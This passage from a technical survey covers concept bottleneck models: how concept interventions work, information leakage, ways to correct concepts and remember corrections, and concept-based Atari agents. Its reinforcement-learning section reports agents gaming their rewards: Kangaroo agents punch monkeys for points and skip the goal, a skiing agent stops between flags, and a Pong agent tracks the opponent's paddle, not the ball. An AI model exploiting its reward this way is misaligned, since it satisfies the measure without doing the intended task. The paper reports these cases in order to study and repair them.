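In this invented example, the model scores an image 0.9 for bone spurs and 0.2 for a narrowed joint space, so the sum in brackets is 0.3 and the probability is 0.57. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and sets its value to 0. The sum drops to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18. With a linear predictor, correcting concept *j* always changes the sum by $w_j(v_j - \hat c_j)$, which here is 2 × (0 − 0.9) = −1.8.

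### Three claims about an intervention

Three conclusions one might draw from this example each need different evidence: that the decision responds to the concept, that the response is correct, and that the response shows what caused the original decision.

Changing a concept changes the model's output as long as the concept's weight isn't zero. For that change to be correct, the weights, the new value and the other concepts must also be right. For example, if a model wrongly detects a bone spur and misses a narrowed joint, correcting only the spur could turn an accidentally correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

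The cause of the original decision is harder to establish. The score of 0.9 might have come from a mark that one hospital puts on the x-rays of its worst cases. Overwriting the score would also remove the mark's influence, so the drop to 0.18 shows that the decision depended on the score, but not that it depended on bone spurs. A concept can also matter even when changing it doesn't change the decision. If a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light and both are present, it will still stop when only one is removed from the concept values.

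Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, give an example in which the model's decision did not follow the visible evidence. When they masked the parts of a hummingbird that several concepts describe, some of those concepts' scores rose and two of the four concepts displayed in the example became wrong, but the model still named the right species.

Nearly all the experiments on interventions use concept bottleneck models with learned weights. In a system with a symbolic executor, such as NS-CL, fixed rules determine how a correction changes the answer, so the effect can be calculated without an experiment. For "How many red things are there?", changing one object's score for "red" from 0.95 to 0 lowers the count by 0.95. The new answer is correct if the program and the other values are correct. The executor also has no weights that could learn to use extra information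 in the scores. Training can still produce scores that give right answers for the wrong reasons, as in a reasoning shortcut. Findings about missing concepts and mistaken corrections also apply to these systems, because a fixed rule can't compensate for a wrong or absent value.

### How a score can carry extra information

Suppose a model has a concept "black wings" and must distinguish crows from ravens. Both species have black wings, but the model might score crows at 0.91 and ravens at 0.97. Every score rounds to "present", so the concept's accuracy is perfect, yet the label predictor can still separate the species with a threshold at 0.94. If an expert correctly confirms that a crow has black wings by setting its score to 1, the model misclassifies the crow as a raven.

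This is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of it through mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. With $C_i$ for the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ for the model's representation of it and *Y* for the label, the two forms are:

$$\text{task leakage:}\quad I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

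$$\text{inter-concept leakage:}\quad I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

If crows and ravens are equally common, the true value of "black wings" provides 0 bits of information about the species, while the model's score provides 1 bit, which is enough to tell the two apart.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training rewards a representation for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, the representation could encode the whole input. Training even encourages it to include extra information if that helps to predict the label.

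### Measuring and reducing leakage

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties of the images from the concept list and checked whether the model's representations revealed them anyway. For a withheld property *N*, true concepts *C* and representations *Z*, they calculate

$$\frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)}$$

where *H* stands for uncertainty, which they estimate with small classifiers. A value of 0% means that the representations reveal nothing about the property beyond what the true concepts reveal.

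The proposed remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty to training. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is essentially the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Crows and ravens would then both score about +3 for "black wings", so the score would no longer distinguish them. The targets are also natural values to use in interventions. In an ordinary bottleneck with unbounded scores, a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score, so researchers usually substitute the 95th percentile of the scores in the data.

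The table compares four models on bird photographs and on MPI3D, a set of images with known properties in which the task is to name an object's shape. The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector rather than a single number. All figures are percentages.

| | Leakage, MPI3D | Label accuracy, MPI3D | Leakage, birds | Label accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 35.0 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
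| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2 | 100.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Minimal bottleneck, strongest penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On MPI3D, the ordinary bottleneck predicts shapes almost perfectly, although its listed concepts support an accuracy of only about 25%. Most of its success therefore comes from information outside those concepts, and anyone reading its concept values as an explanation would be badly misled. On birds, the listed concepts are much more informative, and the penalty lowers accuracy by only four points.

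Models can also retain information that is useless for the task. In Shapes3D, the orientation of the scene is irrelevant to the label. The ordinary bottleneck's representations still reduced uncertainty about the orientation by 20.6%, whereas the minimal bottleneck's representations did not reduce it at all.

Researchers test interventions by plotting accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, correcting several concepts sometimes made ordinary bottlenecks less accurate. Minimal bottlenecks with a weak or medium penalty gained the most accuracy, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On animal photographs, where all the models had little leakage, their curves were nearly identical.

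Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the total information that the concepts contain about the input, while rewarding information about the label. When they added this penalty to a standard bottleneck on a bird dataset, one leakage score fell from 4.7 to 2.0, but another, which measures information spread across many concepts, fell only from 66.3 to 62.3. Label accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. The penalty reduces leakage without eliminating it, which probably explains why accuracy didn't drop as it did with the strongest penalty in the other study.

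The intervention curves of the penalised models rose steadily, while those of standard bottlenecks dipped in the middle. It is less clear why the method works. The penalty is meant to reduce the information a bottleneck contains about the input, but Galliamov and colleagues found that the standard bottlenecks sometimes contained less of it than the penalised ones. They suggest that standard models discard useful information as well as irrelevant information.

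Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the crow-and-raven code, but it doesn't stop all leakage either. Galliamov and colleagues measured a leakage score of 4.3 for bottlenecks with rounded concepts, close to the 4.7 for graded ones. A network whose concepts and label predictor are trained together can still set a concept to the wrong value when that helps predict the label.

#### How the network organises its concepts

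Huang and colleagues examine an earlier stage, the filters in the image network, which respond to visual patterns. They sort the filters into 16 groups and measure whether the filters in a group respond mainly to the same concept and whether most of a concept's filters are in one group. Their "concept integrity score" is the geometric mean of the two measures. A training penalty that makes filters within a group more alike raised the score on birds from 0.50 to 0.62.

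They then replaced concept values with correct ones and, separately, with deliberately wrong ones. The second test is useful because wrong values, like correct ones, have no effect on a model that bypasses its concepts. On birds, their model improved more than the CEM when given correct values and worsened more when given wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues associate a stronger response with higher integrity, but their results only partly support this. The standard bottleneck had a lower integrity score than their model on all three datasets, yet their model's gain from correct values only "approaches" that of the standard bottleneck. The CEM's weak response may therefore have more to do with its use of vectors than with how its filters are organised. Each curve also comes from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues describe the result as responsiveness, not as a measurement of leakage.

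### The case for leakage

Almudévar and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable because it shows that predictions rely less on unnamed information. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, since annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task needs. If the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. To become accurate, it has to get the missing information from the image some other way. A model without leakage doesn't give a complete explanation here either, because its concepts can't fully account for the right answer.

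He therefore distinguishes "benign" leakage, which meets two conditions. The extra information must make up for what the concept list lacks, and each concept's own information must stay in a separate part that an intervention can overwrite without destroying the rest. To encourage this, he adds a term to training that penalises wrong labels after all the listed concepts have been set to their true values:

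$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\ y\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The term trains the label predictor to use corrected values and the network to supply any information those values lack.

In the main example, a bird classifier has only 22 named concepts, plus 500 unnamed values that can carry any information. With a strong weight on the new term, the classifier's accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck with very little leakage, and the two models detected the named concepts about equally well. After several corrections, the classifier was more accurate than the bottleneck was with all 22 concepts corrected. The term also made an ordinary network respond properly to interventions on 22 of its neurons, although nobody had trained those neurons to match concepts.

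Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can do harm. Without the new term, some leaky models almost stopped responding to interventions when concepts were missing. So whether interventions work depends less on whether there is leakage than on where the extra information is and how the label predictor has learned to use it. In the crow-and-raven example, the code is stored in the same number as the concept, so an intervention destroys the code. Storing the code in a separate set of unnamed values avoids this.

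His argument that a model with leakage is as interpretable as one without it is weaker. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of them matched, about as many as between two training runs of the model without leakage. But hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the gap between 47.6% and 73.3% suggests that the unnamed values matter a great deal. The example supports the claims that changing a concept changes the decision and that the change is usually correct, but it doesn't show that the named concepts caused the original decision.

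#### When the images change

The defence depends on test images resembling the training images. A year earlier, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when they differ. An expert may still be able to identify the concepts in a noisy x-ray, so interventions could be especially valuable on such images.

Adding black and white specks to bird photographs reduced an ordinary bottleneck's accuracy to 14.4%, but correcting all the concepts raised it to 98.0%, the same as on clean images. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit of correction, because the concept values in this dataset are the same for every bird of a species, so a full set of correct values nearly identifies the species. A model with an extra path from the image to the label reached only 50.3% on noisy images after the same corrections, compared with 88.1% on clean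 ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this "leakage poisoning". In an ordinary bottleneck, an intervention replaces a concept's score with a constant, so once every score has been replaced, nothing from the noisy image remains. In a CEM, the network computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention only chooses between them, and the noise affects both.

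Their remedy, MixCEM, builds each vector from a constant part $\bar c$ and a part *r*(*x*) that depends on the image:

$$c = \bar c + (1 - H(\hat p))\, r(x)$$

*H* is the uncertainty, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability. At a probability of 0.99, *H* is 0.08, so 92% of the image-dependent part remains, and at 0.5, *H* is 1, so none remains. On noisy animal photographs with an incomplete concept list, MixCEM was up to about 48 points more accurate than the CEM after interventions, but it didn't always regain the accuracy it had on clean images. The method depends on the model becoming less certain when an image is unfamiliar, but many networks remain confident when they are wrong.

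The 2026 defence accepts that distribution shift is a legitimate concern but doesn't try to resolve it. Training with the new term teaches a model to combine corrected concepts with leaked information from familiar images, but provides no reason to trust that information when the images change. This is a serious limitation for a system whose users will correct it mainly in unusual cases.

### Corrections by experts and language models

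Real datasets make it hard to tell whether an intervention failed because of the model, the concept list or the person making the correction. The synthetic benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* separates these causes. Models classify cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" according to a known rule about their body parts. The training data contain six of ten kinds of feet, while the test data contain all ten.

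The benchmark compares three sources of corrections: the values recorded in the dataset (perfect corrections), a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that judges each concept from the image. The table shows a standard bottleneck's percentage accuracy before any correction and after correcting all uncertain concepts. A network without concepts reached 88%.

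| Concept list | No correction | Perfect | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Concepts people would list from the training data | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 68.4 | 58.7 | 49.9 |

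When the bottleneck used the right concepts, perfect corrections made it more accurate than the network without concepts, but they made it less accurate when it used any of the three automated concept lists.

A control experiment shows why. The researchers rounded each of the model's scores to "present" or "absent". This left the model's answer for every concept unchanged, but on the automated lists accuracy fell by about as much as after real corrections. The models had relied on information in the exact scores that any intervention erased. The same drop occurred on two real datasets. The test requires no concept annotations, so anyone can run it before offering interventions to users.

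The language model was also right about 80% of the time on the first two lists, but its corrections achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the expert's. Most of its mistakes were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that the bottleneck itself could not detect and that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sources' answers about knees alone, their usefulness switched too. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a corrector will help.

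#### When a needed concept is missing

The second list in the table names the six kinds of feet in the training data, but the true rule depends only on whether feet are pointed or flat. In the test set, 40% of robots have a kind of foot that isn't on the list, so every foot concept is false for them and no correction can indicate whether their feet are pointed or flat. With all concepts corrected, the bottleneck classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others.

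This also directly tests whether leakage can make up for a missing concept. Three designs that pass additional information from the image, including the CEM, did no better than the network without concepts, even with perfect corrections. The CEM's vectors did contain the missing shape, but in a form that the label predictor had never learned to use. A classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could read the shape from the vectors with 99% accuracy, but one trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate, depending on the kind of foot. This supports the worry about distribution shift, although the researchers did not test the training term that Espinosa Zarlenga proposes.

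#### Many conditions at once

A second task in the benchmark, judging whether a Sudoku board is valid, is closer to a symbolic program. A board is valid only if 27 conditions hold, one for each row, column and block. A model must either decide with 99% accuracy or pass the board to a person. With clear images, the standard bottleneck decided 79.8% of boards by itself, compared with 2.6% for a network without concepts.

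Checking concepts by hand did not always settle the decision. For three of the four designs, including the standard bottleneck, between 38% and 49% of the boards on which they had abstained remained undecided after a person had verified all 27 conditions. Their learned label predictors still gave uncertain predictions for boards that broke only a few rules. A symbolic executor has a clear advantage here, because its fixed "and" would reject such a board as soon as one condition was false.

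An executor would still be vulnerable to small detection errors. If each of 27 independent detectors is wrong 1% of the time, about 24% of boards contain at least one error, and at 3% the share rises to 56%. When the researchers made the images harder to read, each detector became a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with an error rose from a quarter to more than half.

### Which concept to correct first

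People rarely have time to check every concept. A common policy is to start with the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain, but this ignores how much the concept affects the decision. Suppose the arthritis model also has a concept "swelling" with a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1, and its probability for "spurs" is 0.8. Correcting "swelling" changes the sum by at most 0.05, while correcting "spurs" can change it by 1.6. *Measuring What Matters* therefore selects the concepts most likely to change the label.

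With the concepts of the true rule, a single perfect correction per robot raised the bottleneck's accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%, and correcting all uncertain concepts added only another 0.2 points. With the simulated expert, who is wrong a fifth of the time, one correction gave 88.6% but correcting everything gave 86.0%, because the expert's mistakes replaced some values that the model had right.

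A developer can also accidentally remove most of the benefit of corrections. In another experiment, the researchers required the weight for knees to be at least zero, which a reasonable person might do because knees occur in both classes. The true weight was negative, so training set it to zero. Before any corrections, this model was more accurate than the unrestricted one because it ignored a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting all its concepts gained only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model.

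#### Updating related concepts

If an expert tells a model that a bird has black wings, a black tail becomes more likely too. An ordinary bottleneck leaves the tail's score unchanged. Stochastic concept bottleneck models represent the concepts' unbounded scores by a joint normal distribution with means *μ* and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the scores vary together. After someone sets the concepts in *S* to the scores $\eta'_S$, the means of the remaining concepts become

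$$\bar\mu = \mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S)$$

Suppose the mean scores for black wings and a black tail are −1 and −0.5, the variance of the wing score is 4, and the covariance between the two scores is 2. If an expert raises the wing score by 4, to 3, the mean tail score rises by 2/4 × 4 = 2, to 1.5. The probability of a black tail then rises from 0.38 to 0.82.

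*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) adds the covariance between concepts to a finished model without retraining the rest. On a bird dataset, this took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours to train the original model. When the most uncertain concepts were corrected first, accuracy averaged over the whole intervention curve was 95.5% for the ordinary bottleneck and 96.8% with the added covariance. Practising interventions during training raised it to 97.0% but took nearly four hours. These are small gains on a single dataset. In unusual cases, correcting one concept can also make another less accurate. For a bird with black wings and a white tail, a correct intervention on the wings would make the tail's value worse.

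NS-CL has a similar problem, because it scores each colour separately. In the three-object scene described earlier, the blue cube scored 0.05 for red, 0.93 for blue and 0.06 for green. If someone sets "red" to 1 and changes nothing else, *Query* divides by the new total of 1.99 and returns red with a probability of 0.50 and blue with 0.47. *Filter* would still treat the cube as blue. An interface for correcting such a system should therefore change all the values of an attribute together.

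### The Deep Concept Reasoner

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) describes the Deep Concept Reasoner, a middle ground between learned weights and a fixed program. The system represents each concept by both a vector and a truth value between 0 and 1. For every input, neural networks use the vectors to construct a logical rule, which the system applies only to the truth values.

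One network decides whether a concept is relevant to the label, and another whether it should appear as it is or with "not" in front. The rule joins the relevant concepts with "and". If $\psi_i$ is the relevance of concept *i*, and $\ell_i$ is its truth value $c_i$, or $1 - c_i$ if the rule negates it, the result is

$$\hat y = \min_i\, \max(1 - \psi_i,\ \ell_i)$$

An irrelevant concept contributes 1, which has no effect on the minimum. In Barbiero and colleagues' example, the rule for a banana is "not round and yellow":

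| | Soft | Round | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Form in the rule | left out | not round | yellow |
| Contribution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum is 1, so the system classifies the object as a banana. Changing "yellow" to 0 under the same rule makes the result 0. As with an executor, a person can calculate this result without knowing anything about the networks. Barbiero and colleagues use this to generate counterfactuals, which show what would have had to be different. They flip the most relevant concept, then the next most relevant, until the prediction changes.

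The rule shows exactly how the truth values lead to the label for one input, but not why the networks produced that rule. The choice of rule can decide the label by itself. For an object that isn't round, the rule "round" gives 0 and the rule "not round" gives 1. The vectors may contain more information than the truth values, so a network could recognise the banana from its vectors and then produce whatever rule gives the right answer. Leakage would then affect the rule, even though every step of its execution is symbolic. Barbiero and colleagues report that the learned rules match the known ones on test tasks, which makes this less likely on those tasks but doesn't rule it out on others.

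The system's overall behaviour is described by joining the rules for all training inputs with "or". This summary can fail to separate classes that the system separates. If an unripe banana gets the rule "not round and not yellow", joining it with the rule for ripe bananas leaves only "not round", which is also true of a cucumber. The system may well still tell the two apart, but only by producing a different rule for the cucumber, for reasons that appear in neither rule. One way to detect this is to look for inputs with the same truth values but different labels, since the concepts alone can't explain the difference.

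## Correcting classifiers and game-playing agents through their concepts

A radiologist who corrects a wrong value for "bone spur" fixes one diagnosis but doesn't change the model, which will probably repeat the mistake on the next x-ray with a similar artefact. Koh and colleagues left open how a model could learn from such corrections. To make a correction last, someone has to change the concept extractor if it detects a concept wrongly, or the label predictor if it relies on a concept that shouldn't matter.

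### Grey cubes in CLEVR-Hans

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) gave the first full demonstration, using a dataset with deliberately misleading coincidences in its training images. The dataset, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes of CLEVR scenes, with 3,000 training images each. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and in training the cube is always grey. Scenes in the second contain a small metal cube and a small sphere, and in training the sphere is always metal. The third class has no such coincidence. In the test images, the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be either material, so a system that has learned to look for grey cubes will fail on many of them.

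A heat map, a common way to explain an image classifier's decision, marks the pixels that influenced the decision most. It can't show whether the classifier relied on a cube's colour, shape or size, because all three occupy the same pixels. In an example from Stammer and colleagues, a network classified all the coloured training digits correctly but only 23% of the test digits, because it had learned the colours. Yet the heat map for a misclassified zero correctly covered the zero. Because colour and shape share pixels, a user who marks the relevant pixels also can't mark a cube's shape without its colour. When Stammer and colleagues trained an ordinary network to match such markings on CLEVR-Hans3, its test accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%.

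Their own system first lists each object's position, shape, size, colour and material. A second neural network, learned like the label predictor in a bottleneck model, then predicts the class from this list. To explain a decision, a method called integrated gradients gradually raises all the entries from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each. The explanation can now contain the entry "grey", which a user can reject.

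The user's feedback enters training as an additional penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d}\big(A_{id} - \hat e_{id}\big)^2$$

Here $A_{id}$ is 1 if the user considers entry *d* relevant in image *i* and 0 otherwise, $\hat e_{id}$ is the entry's importance in the explanation, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If the user marks "grey" as 0 and its importance in the explanation is 0.8, the squared difference is 0.64, and training reduces it by making the decision depend less on grey.

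The table shows percentage accuracy on validation images, where the large cube is still always grey, and on the test images.

| CLEVR-Hans3 | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary network, heat maps corrected | 99.7 | 70.8 |
| Concept-based system | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Concept-based system, explanations corrected | 100.0 | 91.3 |

The concept-based system still had the fault, but its explicit concepts made it possible to correct most of it. On a version with seven classes, the correction raised the system's accuracy from 91.0% to 95.0%.

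The feedback in these experiments came from a simulated user who supplied the complete rule for every class. Someone who knows all the rules could write them as a program and would hardly need to train a label predictor. A more realistic user might notice only that grey shouldn't matter. For this case, Stammer and colleagues used a penalty on forbidden entries:

$$\lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{id}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{ik}\Big)^2$$

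Now $A_{id}$ is 1 for "grey" and 0 for everything else, $z_{id}$ is the value of the entry, and $\hat y_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class *k*. The penalty is zero if a small change in "grey" leaves the sum of the log probabilities unchanged.

This single rule raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Results varied considerably between training runs, so the size of this drop is uncertain. Still, a lasting correction applies to every later decision, including those the system already got right.

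Later papers also use the dataset. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) reports that NEUMANN, a logic-based system, avoids the planted faults without any correction. However, NEUMANN's designers had given it carefully chosen background knowledge. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) uses the gap between validation and test accuracy as a standard measure of how much a classifier depends on such shortcuts.

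### Merging and deleting concepts

Stammer and colleagues' detector learned its concepts from labelled scenes. *Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer, Wüst and colleagues, 2024) does without these labels. Its system learns to split an image into objects, and each object's vector into blocks, by reconstructing the image. One block may come to represent shape and another colour. A clustering algorithm then groups similar vectors within each block, and each group becomes a concept with a code such as "H5". A new object gets the concept whose stored vectors are closest to its own.

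A person can ask for examples of H5, compare them with examples of H1, or have the system redraw an object with one concept swapped for another. If two groups both mean "purple", the person can merge them by giving them the same code. Deleting a concept removes its stored vectors. Merging and deleting only edit a table, so the image network doesn't need retraining.

The main test was a Sudoku with pictures in place of digits. Every 1 might be a yellow sphere, and the system has to learn this code from up to ten pictures per digit. Pictures fill 51 of the 81 cells, and an ordinary solver then fills in the rest. The solver completed every puzzle when given the true attributes, about 61% with a detector trained on labelled objects, and about 50% with the unlabelled concepts. One misread picture can make a puzzle unsolvable. If errors were independent, a system that read 98.6% of the pictures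 correctly would solve only half the puzzles.

The researchers then had GPT-4 look at examples of each concept and decide which concepts to delete or merge. This helped when there were few pictures per digit but hurt when there were more, because GPT-4's inconsistent descriptions led to the removal of useful concepts. What the paper calls human revision worked much better, but it was done by an algorithm that had access to the true attributes and deleted the concepts it found unimportant. The comparison therefore shows that good revisions help, but it doesn't show that people would make them.

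Stammer, Wüst and colleagues also repeated the grey-cube experiment with one relevant object per class. Accuracy was 99.2% on the validation images but 79.3% on the test images. Setting all the concepts for grey to zero and retraining the classifier reduced the fault more than penalising its explanations did, although they tried this on only one model.

Finding all the concepts for grey may take some work. In an explanation for the class "large grey cube", four of the five listed concepts stood for grey, and one of those four also covered red. Deleting only the most obvious one would leave the classifier three others, and deleting all four would also remove some information about red.

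### Remembering corrections

The methods above remove a concept from every decision. If a concept is relevant but the extractor sometimes gets it wrong, a person would rather correct its value in similar images. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory to bottleneck models for this purpose. When someone corrects an image's concepts, the memory stores the correction with the image's vector. For a new image, the system finds the nearest stored vector and applies its correction if the distance is below a threshold. Otherwise, it keeps the model's values. The threshold is the largest one that doesn't make the model less accurate on known data.

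They compared the memory with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the same corrected examples. The table shows the percentage of correct labels. In both digit tasks, the concept is the digit and the label is whether it is odd or even.

| Task | Original model | With memory | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Digits, very few nines in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
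| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

On the bird photographs for which the memory found a match, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. This was a fairly easy test, because the new images were blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of the photographs that had been corrected. A harder test applied a model trained on handwritten digits to photographed numbers. The memory raised accuracy from 51.0%, which is close to guessing, to 57.3%.

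Fine-tuning was better on two of the three tasks, and far better on the coloured digits. But people can read a memory and delete a correction that turns out to be wrong, whereas a fine-tuned model mixes all corrections into its weights. All the corrections in the experiments were simulated and correct, but a wrong one would affect every similar image until somebody removed it.

People can also use the memory to find likely mistakes. On the digits with misleading colours, it separated wrong decisions from right ones with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's confidence scored only 0.66, presumably because a model that relies on colour is confident even when the colour is misleading. Finding mistakes with the memory required a few examples without the misleading colours.

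A single correction can also fix several related concepts in an image. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), a person corrects the example to which the model compares the image. This helped most on birds, whose attributes are strongly correlated, and little on photographs of celebrities.

### Removing a concept and retraining

Deleting a concept from a bottleneck model may not be enough to correct it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that the remaining concepts may still carry information about the deleted one, which is a form of leakage. A model that relied heavily on the deleted concept may also never have learned the right concepts.

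Their example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from land birds by the background. After a person has marked concepts such as "beach" as unwanted, the method uses the model's own scores for these concepts to estimate which training images have a misleading background. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairs of background scores and labels from pairs with randomly shuffled labels. If this classifier gives a pair the probability *η* of being shuffled, the image gets the weight

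$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Suppose half the training birds are waterbirds, and 95% of all birds appear on the matching background. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real pairs but 25% of the shuffled ones. For these images, *η* is therefore 0.25/0.275, or 0.91, and each gets a weight of 10. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.53. After reweighting, the background no longer predicts the label. The method also pastes other backgrounds, such as bamboo, into images that would encourage the shortcut, and then retrains the whole model.

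Enouen and Galhotra report gains of up to 26% in accuracy on the worst-performing group of images. They got feedback from both people and a language model. The people only had to say which concepts the model shouldn't use, not correct individual images. But the method assumes that an unwanted concept is irrelevant to every class, and it can only remove faults that appear among the concepts the model shows.

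### A Pong player that followed its opponent

Game-playing agents can go wrong in the same way. They learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by trial and error from rewards. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces Atari-playing agents called successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots. A SCoBot starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed functions calculate relations from this list, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to use these values to choose actions, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree. In a skiing game, for example, one path through the tree leads to "right" because the left flag is more than 15 pixels from the skier.

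In Pong, two players return a ball with paddles that move up and down. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of a successful agent and found that the agent compared the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

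To confirm this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's performance fell to the level of random play, and so did the performance of ordinary deep networks. The deep networks had seemed to be playing sensibly because their heat maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. The heat maps showed that the opponent mattered but not how the networks used it.

To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it. The new agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden, and its average score was 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before the repair.

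#### Adding concepts to the reward

In other games the problem was the reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys on the lowest floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch them. Delfosse and colleagues used the positions of the objects to add a reward for moving towards the joey, and the new agents completed the level.

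In the skiing game, agents receive most of their reward at the end, for the number of gates they passed, so it is hard to learn which movements earned it. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's distance to the two flags of the next gate, but the agent learned to stop between the flags. They then added a reward for speed, which solved the problem. A person can therefore still write the wrong reward from readable concepts, and may only find out by watching the agent.

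The table compares average scores before and after this guidance. The researchers changed some rewards and removed concepts they considered unimportant for each game.

| Game | Without guidance | With guidance | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
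| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The correction in Pong didn't lower the agent's score, but guidance in Boxing lowered it by 28 points. For Boxing, the researchers had removed the objects' previous positions and speeds, so the agent could no longer tell how its opponent was moving, which probably explains the drop. People can misjudge which concepts an agent needs, even when they can read the list of concepts.

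#### Shortcuts that remain

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on small changes to 17 Atari games. Most of the changes made a game easier, such as stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. Every kind of agent did worse overall on the altered games, though the performance of SCoBots fell the least, by about 20%. In a study of 128 people, participants adapted far better than the agents after practising one game each for only 10 to 15 minutes. So explicit objects and relations seem to reduce an agent's reliance on shortcuts, but a policy built from them can still contain undetected faults.

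### Concept-based policies since 2025

A large policy may contain too many concepts for a person to check them all. *Prism* (2026) suggests that how often a concept is used is a poor guide to which ones to check first. Its agent assigns each game situation to one of a set of concepts, which then determines the move. When the researchers replaced the moves for one concept with random legal ones, the share of games won fell by 48 percentage points, although the concept occurred in only 15% of situations. Replacing the moves for the most common concept, which occurred in 33%, lowered the share by only 9 points. For three concepts, random moves were better than the agent's own, so those concepts are obvious candidates for correction. However, the test measures how much bad moves matter in a kind of situation, not whether people have understood the concept.

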